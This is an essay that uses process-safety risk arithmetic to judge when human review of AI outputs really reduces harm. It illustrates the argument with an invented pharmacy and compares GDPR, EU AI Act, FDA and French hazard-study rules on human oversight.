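# When human oversight counts as a safety control

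## What it means for a human review to reduce risk

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person watches the system or approves its output, and can step in. Hospitals, armies and public agencies use it, and many laws and company policies name it as a safeguard against the errors of artificial intelligence. But having a reviewer does not guarantee that anyone is safer. Process safety, the branch of engineering that tries to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants, has long dealt with this problem because plants also depend on people to check gauges and answer alarms. It offers a vocabulary and some fairly simple arithmetic for judging whether a reviewer reduces risk.

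Suppose an AI system at a hospital pharmacy drafts 10,000 medication orders a month, and a pharmacist must approve each one before a patient gets the drug. Ten of the drafts are dangerous, for example because the dose is far too high. The number that reach patients depends on the miss probability, the chance that the review lets a dangerous order through. If the pharmacist approves everything unread, or if the screen leaves out the patient's weight so that a lethal dose looks like any other, the miss probability is 1 and all ten get through. If a hurried pharmacist catches one dangerous order in five, the miss probability is 0.8 and eight get through on average. With a miss probability of 0.1, an average of one gets through each month.

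On paper, these three pharmacies have the same policy, the same log of approvals and the same named person to call when something goes wrong. Their overall accuracy is also nearly the same, since a pharmacist who approves everything is still right on about 99.9% of the orders. A legal commentary on Mondaq distinguishes the stated control (what a policy promises), the operating control (the mechanism that carries out the promise) and the evidence that it operated. The pharmacies' logs have a weakness that the commentary warns about, which is that an approval record may show that someone approved without showing what information that person had.

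### The terms and the formula

A hazard is a source of possible harm, here a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. An initiating event is something that could lead to that harm if nothing else stopped it. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020), written for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines it in roughly this way. In the pharmacy, the initiating event is the AI's dangerous draft. When that draft reaches the pharmacist, it creates a demand, an occasion when the control must work. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* describes a demand as "an opportunity to act, and thus, to fail". The pharmacist handles 10,000 orders but faces only ten demands, so good work on the other 9,990 orders is weak evidence of how well the pharmacist handles those ten.

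The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a control fails when it is needed. For a review step, this is the miss probability. The risk reduction factor is one divided by the PFD. In an example from *layers of protection analysis*, a guide by the consultancy Primatech, a PFD of 0.01 gives a factor of 100. The three pharmacies have factors of 1, 1.25 and 10.

Engineers can estimate a device's probability of failure on demand (PFD) by multiplying its rate of unnoticed failures by half the interval between tests. A valve that fails unnoticed once in ten years on average, and is tested every year, has a PFD of about 0.05. Nobody has an equivalent formula for a human reviewer such as a pharmacist. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, replaces the PFD with the human error probability per demand, followed by a question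 mark, and asks how anyone would establish that an operator stays as reliable as first estimated. This matters because a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, may rely on a PFD for the human reviewer.

With these terms the basic formula is short:

$$\text{frequency of harm} = \text{frequency of demands} \times PFD_1 \times PFD_2 \times \dots$$

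Each independent control has its own probability of failure on demand (PFD). Controls are independent if whatever caused the error, or defeated one control, does not also defeat the next. In the hypothetical hospital, ten demands a month on a pharmacist with a PFD of 0.1 result in one harmful order a month. Adding an independent automatic dose limit at the dispensing cabinet, also with a PFD of 0.1, reduces this to one every ten months. Multiplying the PFDs assumes that an accident happens only if every protection layer fails, as teaching slides from Purdue University explain.

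Engineers use a fuller version in layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method that chemical companies and AIChE's process safety centre developed in the 1990s. In Britain it gained importance after December 2005, when a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot and the vapour exploded. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), written by specialists from industry and the regulator, gives the formula as

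$$f^{C} = \sum_i \left( f_i \times \prod_m P^{EE}_{im} \times \prod_j PFD_{ij} \times \prod_k P^{CM}_{ik} \right)$$

Here $f_i$ is the frequency of initiating event $i$. The $P^{EE}$ terms are the probabilities of conditions that must hold for the event to matter (the tank must be filling, for instance). The $P^{CM}$ terms are probabilities of outside circumstances such as ignition or calm weather. The analyst calculates the product for each initiating event and adds the results.

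Chambers calculates how often a tank overfill would lead to an explosion, using numbers typical of the studies that companies submit to HSE, though neither he nor HSE endorses them for use elsewhere. Staff connect the wrong tank once in 200 operations, and the site fills a tank 50 times a year, so this error alone would cause an overfill about once in four years. He multiplies that frequency by 0.8, the probability of ignition, and by 0.03, the probability of calm weather. He then includes three controls, each with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1: an alarm that a control-room operator answers, a separate level check by an operator in the field, and an automatic trip. This gives 6 × 10⁻⁶ explosions a year. Without the field operator's check, the figure would be ten times higher.

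The credit (the amount of risk reduction) that an analyst gives to a person affects how reliable the site's other safety systems must be. In the same example, Chambers's five initiating events together come to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, against a target of 10⁻⁷, so the site needs a further safety system with a PFD of about 0.0046. Without credit for the field operator, that system would have to be ten times as reliable. If an analyst credits a human check that does nothing, the site will therefore buy weaker equipment than it needs.

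A control's PFD also depends on the initiating event. In Chambers's table, the alarm has a PFD of 0.1 when staff connect the wrong tank but a PFD of 1 when the level gauge sticks, because the alarm takes its reading from that gauge. In the invented pharmacy, suppose that six of the ten dangerous drafts come from the AI's arithmetic and four from a wrong weight in the patient's record. A pharmacist who recalculates the dose from the recorded weight might miss a tenth of the arithmetic errors and all of the weight errors. Then 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 dangerous orders a month would get through. A PFD of 0.1 would be correct for the arithmetic errors the hospital had in mind but far too low for the review as a whole.

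Risk also depends on the volume of orders. If the hospital doubles its orders to 20,000 a month and the AI errs at the same rate, the number of dangerous orders the pharmacist must catch doubles to 20, and the good pharmacist misses two a month instead of one. This optimistically assumes that the pharmacist stays just as attentive with twice the work.

People can also appear on both sides of the formula, causing errors and checking for them. At the fuel depot, staff connect the wrong tank and staff check the level. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* reports that when HSE reviewed early studies of overfill protection after Buncefield, common failings included overly optimistic human error probabilities and double counting of the benefit from human tasks. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that oversight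 can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. In the pharmacy, a reviewer who mistakenly changes one safe order in 2,000 into a dangerous one adds about five dangerous orders a month. With a miss probability of 0.8, the monthly total is about 13, compared with 10 without review, so patients would be better off without it.

### When the error gets through but does less damage

So far the arithmetic has covered only the number of events. Risk also depends on consequence, meaning how bad the result is, and some controls affect only that. AIChE's definition of a protection layer therefore includes human actions that reduce the likelihood of a loss event, its severity, or both. Engineers often draw the distinction as a bow tie, with causes and prevention on the left, the loss of control at the knot, and mitigation and outcomes on the right.

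Suppose that in the invented pharmacy all ten dangerous orders get through, each capable of one unit of harm. A nurse who checks on patients after the first dose recognises half of the overdoses and stops the treatment, which cuts the harm in those cases from 1 unit to 0.2. Total harm is then

$$5 \times 1 + 5 \times 0.2 = 6 \text{ units}$$

instead of 10. Ten errors still reached patients. A hospital that counted only errors would give the nurse no credit, and one that counted detections would give too much, because the nurse catches 50% of the overdoses but removes 40% of the harm. If the good pharmacist also works upstream, and the nurse does equally well with the one order a month that slips past, expected harm drops to 0.6 units. The second assumption is doubtful. An overdose subtle enough to fool the pharmacist may well fool the nurse.

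This result depends heavily on the value of 0.2, which depends on timing. For a drug that accumulates over days, stopping after one dose may prevent nearly all of the injury, while for a drug that kills at once, the nurse's check prevents nothing. According to the commentary on Mondaq, advance approval may prevent an action by an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself), but review after a payment has gone out can only help to detect and repair errors. Calling both "human review" hides which risk each can reduce. Chambers likewise gives the field operator at the fuel depot no credit unless he can stop the filling before the tank overflows.

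### What else the person may be there for

Organisations put people into automated decisions for many reasons besides preventing errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law treats such people, lists nine roles, which can overlap, and does not rank them by safety. The right-hand column below shows the formula applied to each role.

| Role | What the person is there to do | How it could lower harm from errors |
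|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix wrong outputs, fit them to the individual case, counter bias | Directly, through the miss probability |
| Resilience | Take over, or stop the system, when it breaks down | Largely through severity |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | If the reasons help someone contest a mistake in time |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person whom the decision affects | No direct effect |
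| Accountability | Carry legal or moral responsibility | If the prospect of blame makes people more careful |
| Stand-in | Show that something has been done about the risk | None by itself |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Fewer actions, so fewer demands |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | None by itself |
| Interface | Help users deal with the system | If it keeps wrong information out |

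There can be good reasons to keep a reviewer who reduces no risk. Crootof and colleagues give the example of criminal sentencing, where the defendant's dignity and the need for someone to give reasons might justify keeping a human judge even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better. Similarly, people may deserve to put their case to someone who can reconsider it, whether or not appeals improve the average decision. An appeal can also limit reversible harm, such as when an agency wrongly withholds wages, but not irreversible harm such as an overdose.

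A less respectable reason to put a person in a system is to have someone to blame when it fails. Researchers call this person a "moral crumple zone", because taking the blame protects the system and those who designed or bought it. Crootof and colleagues describe the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another vessel in 2017 after a confusing touchscreen let the crew transfer steering control without knowing it. Ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system, although it later decided to replace the touchscreens with physical throttles and wheels. Replacing the touchscreens could lower the chance of another collision, whereas charging the captain only settled who was responsible for this one.

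The power a person needs depends on their role. Crootof and colleagues argue that someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, someone who only explains it needs insight into the machine's decision, and someone who is there only to take on liability may need no power at all. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify set-ups by what the human can change. With a route planner, a driver might accept or reject a single route, choose among several, or shape the plan from the start. The researchers expect the most from heavy involvement, and think people who can only say "proceed" or "halt" are especially likely to tire and to trust the machine too much. Their argument is theoretical, and the ranking need not hold for safety. A pharmacist who can only reject orders can still stop every overdose, and cannot turn a safe order into a dangerous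 one.

Even when a reviewer's role is plainly to correct errors, a figure for the benefit can be hard to interpret. Michigan's MIDAS system accused people of unemployment fraud and began to take their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of its determinations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The gap suggests that reviewers helped, but the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. These figures also don't give the probability that a reviewer would miss a false accusation. Calculating that would require knowing how many false accusations reached the reviewers and how many they rejected. Even if the reviewers did help, a process that wrongly accuses people in 44% of its findings is a poor safeguard.

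### The removal test

Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by whether harms become less likely and less severe. An organisation can apply this test to a single step by asking which harms would become more frequent or more severe without it. A review is a control if there is evidence that removing it would have such an effect. If nobody can show an effect on harm, the duty to approve or sign is a procedural role, even if it does much for accountability or dignity.

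The harm has to be specified before asking whether a human review reduces the risk of it. If being judged by a machine counts as a harm, a human decision-maker reduces it just by being there, so any review with one would pass the test. For the pharmacy, the harm is injury to patients from wrong orders.

The comparison must also be with what would really happen without the review, since other people adjust. The good pharmacist stops nine of the ten dangerous orders each month. But the doctors may read the AI's drafts carelessly because they know a pharmacist will check them. If they would catch four of the ten themselves without the pharmacist, removing the review would raise the number that reach patients from one to six, so the review prevents five a month. A review can also reduce harm just by slowing orders down. A pharmacist who misses every dangerous order but can approve only 5,000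 orders a month halves the number of overdoses, but patients have to wait for the other 5,000 orders.

A review can reduce risk and still leave patients worse off if it leads a hospital to adopt a dangerous system. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, when people are given the responsibility to prevent harm without the means. Crootof and colleagues cite an argument by Ben Green, who has studied government policies on human oversight, that requiring oversight can legitimise the use of faulty algorithms. Suppose that four dangerous orders a month reached patients in the invented hospital before the AI arrived, and that managers bought the system because a pharmacist would approve every draft. If the pharmacist misses a dangerous order with probability 0.8, the review cuts the number reaching patients from ten a month to eight, which is still twice as many as before the purchase.

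## What laws and regulators ask of the human reviewer

Few laws on automated decisions apply anything like the removal test. Many require only that a person take part. Others require that the person have the information, skill and authority to change the outcome. A small number, mostly for industries that handle dangerous substances, let an organisation count a safeguard only if there is evidence that it works. A bank or hospital can comply fully with a rule about presence or authority while its reviewers miss most of the dangerous outputs, so compliance is weak evidence that the miss probability is low.

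### A person must take part

The best-known rule of this sort is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may still make such decisions if it needs them for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if legislation allows them. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

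A human can therefore serve as a safeguard by reviewing a decision afterwards that a machine made alone, at the request of the person affected. But if a human takes part before the decision is made, it is no longer "solely" automated, and Article 22 does not apply. This gives organisations a reason to add a person to the process. If a bank employee clicks "confirm" on every refusal that a computer generates, the bank can argue that it owes the applicant none of these rights.

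Data protection authorities warned in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't set a standard for how often the reviewer must be right.

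The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a debt and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges also reasoned that ruling otherwise would leave a gap in protection, because the bank generally could not explain to the applicant how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

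The SCHUFA judgment is useful for safety because the Court looked beyond formal roles to what happens in practice. But a reviewer's rate of agreement with the machine, a measure the judgment might seem to suggest, is poor evidence of how well the reviewer catches errors, particularly when errors are rare. In the invented pharmacy, a perfect pharmacist approves 99.9% of the orders, and one who reads none of them approves 100%.

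In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with new provisions, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had already advised in its *Guidance on AI and data protection* that reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation rather than apply it routinely, take other factors into account, and have real influence on the result, including the authority to go against the recommendation.

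Whether human review is meaningful also matters less under the British Act, because it permits most solely automated decisions as long as the organisation informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A lender whose reviewers turn out to be rubber-stamping decisions can therefore usually keep its process and add these safeguards. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

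American public agencies face a growing number of similar rules. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, says Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building frameworks for government AI that include inventories, impact assessments, central governance and required human review. He calls this real progress, but worries that policymakers may "confuse human presence with human judgment". An agency can disclose the system, complete the assessment and give an official the technical power to intervene, yet put that official under so much time pressure that deferring to the machine is rational.

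### The person must be able to intervene

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed general duty of human oversight. The duty covers "high-risk" systems, which are either safety-related parts of products such as medical devices (Annex I) or systems for listed uses in areas such as education, asylum and criminal justice (Annex III). The European Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The Act splits responsibility for oversight between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

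The provider's duty is in Article 14. As the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page has it, a high-risk system must be such that it "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The provider must enable the overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- interpret its output correctly;
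- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state.

The measures must also be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer's main duty is to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers can organise this work as they like, but they must use and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

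Article 14 sets no level of risk reduction that oversight must reach, although "effectively overseen" sounds like a demand for results. It says oversight should aim to "prevent or minimise" risks, and the rest of it is about what the overseer can do. If Articles 14 and 26 applied to the three pharmacies in the invented example, the one whose screen leaves out the patient's weight would have a clear problem, because the pharmacist cannot interpret a dose without it. The case against the one where the pharmacist approves everything unread would be stronger under Article 26 than under Article 14, since the provider may have built a good screen. The case of the hurried pharmacist, who catches one dangerous order in five, is harder to judge. This pharmacist is competent and trained, can see everything relevant and can reject any order. The hospital may have broken the law only if the hurry shows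 that it failed to provide "the necessary support", and neither article gives a number of orders per hour at which support becomes inadequate.

A deployer's duty to suspend a system may be more useful than its duty to assign overseers. Under Article 26, a deployer with reason to consider that normal use may present a risk, as the Act defines it, must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use of the system. Evidence that reviewers miss most of the dangerous outputs could be such a reason. But the article requires a deployer to look for that evidence only if the provider's instructions call for it. A provider that wants the review to count as a control could therefore use the instructions to require deployers to measure how well reviewers perform.

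#### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that this is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find it odd that the Act names only this one, when reviewers may also distrust algorithms too much or look for evidence that confirms what they already think. The legislative history does not really explain the choice. In an earlier opinion, the European Parliament had cited experiments on the problem and warned that keeping a human in the loop to correct the machine is not always feasible. The recitals of the final Act, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, no longer contain that passage.

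A provider must enable reviewers to be aware of people's tendency to over-trust computers, but this duty does not extend to reducing that bias. An on-screen warning might make every pharmacist aware of the bias without helping any of them spot a wrong dose.

Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the duty to raise awareness of the bias falls only on the provider, although the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace, where workload, incentives and habit all affect how closely people check. Article 26 requires deployers to choose competent and trained people, but it doesn't mention the bias. Enforcement is also difficult. To prove that an overseer relied too much on the machine, an authority would need to know the right decision, which is often disputed or unknown, for example when deciding whether a person deserves a benefit or a job. Proof is easier where errors are clearly defined, as when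 a hospital establishes after the fact that a dose was ten times too high.

They propose that technical standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias and that both providers and deployers be responsible for the bias. They also ask whether the law should regulate the risk of the bias itself instead of requiring only that people know about it.

#### Two people for a face match

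The Act sets more detailed review requirements for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by matching faces in camera footage against a database. Under Article 14, a deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

This requirement comes closer than anything else in the article to specifying a control, because the reviewers must take a prescribed action before the next step can go ahead. But two officers who check a match "separately" may still make the same mistake if they see the same blurred image and the same confidence score. Recital 73 of the Act adds that the check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that it could be sufficient for the system to record the two verifications automatically in its logs. Such a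 log shows that two people confirmed the match, but not whether either of them would have rejected a wrong one.

The two-person rule also has a large exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception can remove the second check where a mistake is especially harmful. When police use such a system on recorded material to search for a particular suspect, Article 26 still requires them to request authorisation in advance or within 48 hours, except for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts. The authorisation must come from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to judicial review. Police also may not base a decision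 that has adverse legal effects on someone solely on the system's output. Requiring authorisation limits how often police use the system, and so how many matches people have to check, but the authority that grants it doesn't check the matches.

#### When the European duties begin

Organisations do not yet have to comply with Articles 14 and 26. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. In general, a system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. The Omnibus also weakened a general duty on staff training, so organisations must now take measures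 to support the development of their staff's "AI literacy" rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. It did not change the wording of the stricter duty in Article 26 to choose trained overseers, according to the July 2026 text in EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

The delay was partly because the harmonised standards were late. These are technical documents that spell out how to meet the Act's requirements, and a provider who follows them is legally presumed to comply. The meaning of "effectively overseen" may depend heavily on them. Article 14 would be a much stronger rule if the standards required providers to test overseers with realistic errors than if they required only a stop button and a training manual.

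Official guidance is also incomplete. On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published three sets of draft guidelines to help organisations work out whether a system is high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) gives 23 June as the deadline for comments. In the general set, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the Commission promises further guidelines on how to comply with the high-risk requirements. The Omnibus confirms that these should cover Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26, which include the rules on oversight. None of this guidance binds the courts. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has a more specific document, *Human oversight guideline*, which covers only Article 14 and refers to the Act as it stood in June 2024.

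#### When a reviewer changes the status of the product

According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, the draft guidelines don't allow a provider to avoid the high-risk rules by promising that a person will always make the final decision. Human involvement doesn't affect the classification, because it doesn't change the system's intended purpose or area of use. Human oversight is itself one of the requirements that a high-risk system must meet.

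In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the device rules that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. One condition is that the software must let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional is not intended to "rely primarily" on them. Other conditions also apply, so software that analyses medical images, for example, remains a device even if a professional can review the basis for its recommendations.

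The FDA explained the test in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), which it revised in January 2026. The 2022 version advised developers to describe in plain language the software's purpose, the inputs it needs, how the algorithm works, and the data and studies behind it. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data about the individual patient. The agency also considered urgency, because a clinician in an emergency may not have time to independently review the basis of a recommendation.

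These conditions are sensible. A pharmacist has a chance of finding an error if the software shows the recorded weight, the formula and the source of the dosing rule, but not if it shows only "give 40 mg". But the exclusion depends on what the software allows clinicians to do and the intent behind it, and no one has to show that clinicians actually check. If the software in the invented pharmacy displays all of this information and meets the other conditions, it could fall outside the FDA's device rules even when the pharmacist approves every order without reading it. The assumed review in effect replaces a regulator's scrutiny of the product. That makes it more important that the review works, but the statute provides no way to find out whether it does.

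### The measure must be shown to work

In France, operators of hazardous industrial sites must submit a hazard study that estimates how likely each major accident is and how much damage it would do. Under Article 4 of a ministerial order of 29 September 2005, a safety measure may count in the estimate of probability only if it is effective, acts fast enough for the event it is meant to control, and is tested and maintained to keep it at that level.

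Unlike the AI Act or the GDPR, the order governs which safeguards an analyst may count when calculating risk. If a safeguard fails the test, the operator doesn't necessarily break the law by keeping it, but the analyst must calculate the risk as though it were absent. For example, a worker can go on checking the level in a tank, but if the check fails the test, the analyst cannot use it to lower the estimated probability of an accident.

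In the invented pharmacy, the analogous speed condition would rule out the nurse's check after the first dose if the drug kills at once. Nuclear regulators also ask whether operators have time to complete a manual action. The testing condition is harder to apply to people. An engineer can close a valve once a year to see whether it works, but a pharmacist who knows that a test is under way may read more carefully than usual. "Maintenance" of a reviewer would have to include staffing, practice and workload, which can get worse even if the equipment doesn't change. The order makes whoever wants the credit responsible for solving these problems. Regulators separately set numerical limits on how large that credit can be.

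Article 9 of the AI Act contains a partly similar rule. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, adopt measures against them (preferring better design where feasible) and bring the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". It must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

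If a provider concludes that its system is acceptably safe only because a person will catch nine in ten dangerous outputs, that figure is part of its risk assessment. It would be strange to test the software against a threshold but assume the reviewer's performance without testing it. This is probably the best argument that the Act already requires evidence about human oversight, but it is not conclusive. Article 9 refers to testing the AI system, and the provider does much of that testing before any deployer has hired or trained the people who will oversee it. Until the standards, the guidelines or a court settle the matter, a provider could plausibly test its own interface and leave the rest to the deployer.

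The Omnibus added an EU ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and the ban includes a test of effect. It can apply to a provider who never intended such images if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the safeguards against them are inadequate. A recital explains that preventive measures are adequate if they follow the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images in each specific case. Article 14 has no equivalent wording for human oversight. Spatola suggests that, for public agencies, an equivalent might involve testing whether officials can still detect the system's failures after long exposure to it, monitoring over-reliance after deployment, and checking that officials can use their power to override in practice.

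The table applies the main rules to the hurried pharmacist from the invented example. Some of these rules would not cover a hospital pharmacy, so the last column is meant to show how demanding each rule's test is, not to give legal advice.

| Rule | What it tests | Would the hurried pharmacist pass? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as the authorities interpret it | Authority and competence to change the decision, and consideration of the relevant data | Probably, unless the hurry makes the review a token one |
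| AI Act, Article 14 | Whether the system lets the overseer understand, override and stop it | Yes, if the software is well designed |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competence, training, authority and support | Doubtful, if the hurry comes from understaffing |
| US Cures Act condition | Whether the professional can review the basis of a recommendation | Yes, if the screen shows the basis and there is time to read it |
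| French order, Article 4 | Whether the measure is effective, fast enough, tested and maintained | Little or no credit |

### Whether such rules do harm

Two critics argue that oversight rules can do harm as well as fail to reduce risk. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input. Citing research on human performance, Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require. He says the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can answer any concern about the software by pointing to the official who reviews it.

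Green's argument depends on whether the agency would have adopted the algorithm without the promise of review, as with the invented hospital that bought its AI because a pharmacist would approve every draft. Green's evidence that people are bad at overseeing algorithms supports the claim that the promise is often false. It is weaker evidence that the promise leads agencies to adopt algorithms, since they also buy them to save money and time.

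Green proposes to shift the burden of proof from the individual official to the institution, without abolishing human review. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in that setting and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then examine the plan and approve or reject it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a promising alternative to oversight by individuals. In effect, Green's proposal would apply the French condition earlier, since the agency would need the evidence before it could deploy the system. Institutional review could also become a formality, especially if the agency that wants the algorithm writes the justification. But outsiders could at least check a written claim that reviewers catch a certain share of errors.

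Elish (2019) makes the second criticism, that the operator is blamed for the system's faults, in *Moral Crumple Zones*, which introduced the term. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a lamp in the control room showed only that the system had signalled it to close. The operators believed the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. It is easy to blame the operators, who were much closer to the scene than the people who had designed the lamp.

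The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers rather than on the individual reviewer, and the authorities can fine those who don't comply. The reviewer can still be held to account in other ways, such as dismissal, professional discipline or a criminal charge, and a signed approval makes that easier. Chiodo and colleagues argue that responsibility for the result is clearer when a person makes a single decision at one point than when human and machine pass work back and forth, although the back-and-forth set-ups are easier to explain. An organisation that cares mostly about being able to name a responsible person will therefore tend to prefer a single approval, even where a more involved arrangement would catch more errors.

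Some financial regulators seem to be moving away from reliance on the reviewer. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May 2026 that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, consider it more important for firms to retain overall accountability. Britain already makes named senior managers of banks answerable for their areas of business. This partly meets Elish's objection, because a senior manager can hire more reviewers, change the software or switch it off, which a junior employee who approves transactions usually can't do. However, accountability at the top is still a procedural role until it leads to something that reduces harm, and making a director accountable for a review doesn't test whether the review works.

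The main reply to both critics is that human review does more than catch errors. The GDPR groups the right to human intervention with the rights to state one's view and contest the decision. Someone who has lost a benefit because of a wrong record needs an official who can listen, look at new evidence and reverse the decision. Green's institutional approval would not provide this, since a system that is acceptable on average can still be wrong about a particular person. Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, which helps them decide whether to challenge it.

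This reply justifies keeping a reviewer for people who want to contest a decision, but it doesn't show that routine approval of every output makes anyone safer. A complaint helps the official who hears it by picking out a case that may well be wrong and supplying facts that the machine may not have had. A routine approver has no such help. An appeal also requires the person to know that something has gone wrong and to have time to object. A patient about to receive a tenfold overdose usually has neither the knowledge nor the time, so a hospital cannot use the value of appeals as evidence that the pharmacist's approval step makes patients safer.

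## Defining the review and testing whether it can work

A rule that "a pharmacist approves every order" names a person and a duty, but nobody can test it. A tester would need to know which error the pharmacist is supposed to catch, what the pharmacist can see, and what happens to an order after a rejection. A hospital that wants the review to count as a control has to describe it as a safety function, a specific job that prevents a particular accident or limits its effects. For the invented pharmacy, the description might look like this:

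| What to specify | In the invented pharmacy |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A child receives ten times the right dose of a drug dosed by weight |
| Error | The AI multiplies the weight by the dose per kilogram incorrectly |
| What the reviewer sees | The weight in the patient's record, the hospital's dosing rule and the drafted dose |
| Decision | Approve or reject, without needing anyone's permission |
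| Action | A rejection keeps the dispensing cabinet locked for that order and alerts the doctor |
| Safe state | The patient gets none of the drug until the doctor writes a correct order |

The last row takes the most thought because stopping an order protects a patient from an overdose but can also leave a patient without an urgently needed antibiotic. The hospital would therefore also need a deadline for the doctor's reply and someone else to call if the doctor is busy. A different error, such as prescribing a drug the patient is allergic to, needs its own description because the pharmacist would have to see different information.

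### Omega 20

Engineers at French industrial sites use a method called Omega 20 to judge whether a human check of this kind can work. INERIS, a public institute that studies industrial risks, developed the method and published the current version as *Approach for evaluating human safety barriers* (2009). The French environment ministry funded the research programme behind it, and the chemical company Rhodia helped test it on real installations. INERIS wrote it for risk analysts who don't specialise in human behaviour but must show that a human check meets the conditions of the French order on hazard studies.

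INERIS defines a human safety barrier as human activity that opposes the chain of events leading to an accident. Ordinary production work, such as loading a chemical into a reactor, is not a barrier even if doing it badly would be dangerous.

The method splits each barrier into detection, diagnosis and action, and the barrier fails if any of these steps fails. For example, a worker checking a pipe for leaks before use coats it with foam and blows air through it (detection), recognises bubbles as a leak (diagnosis) and closes the pipe (action).

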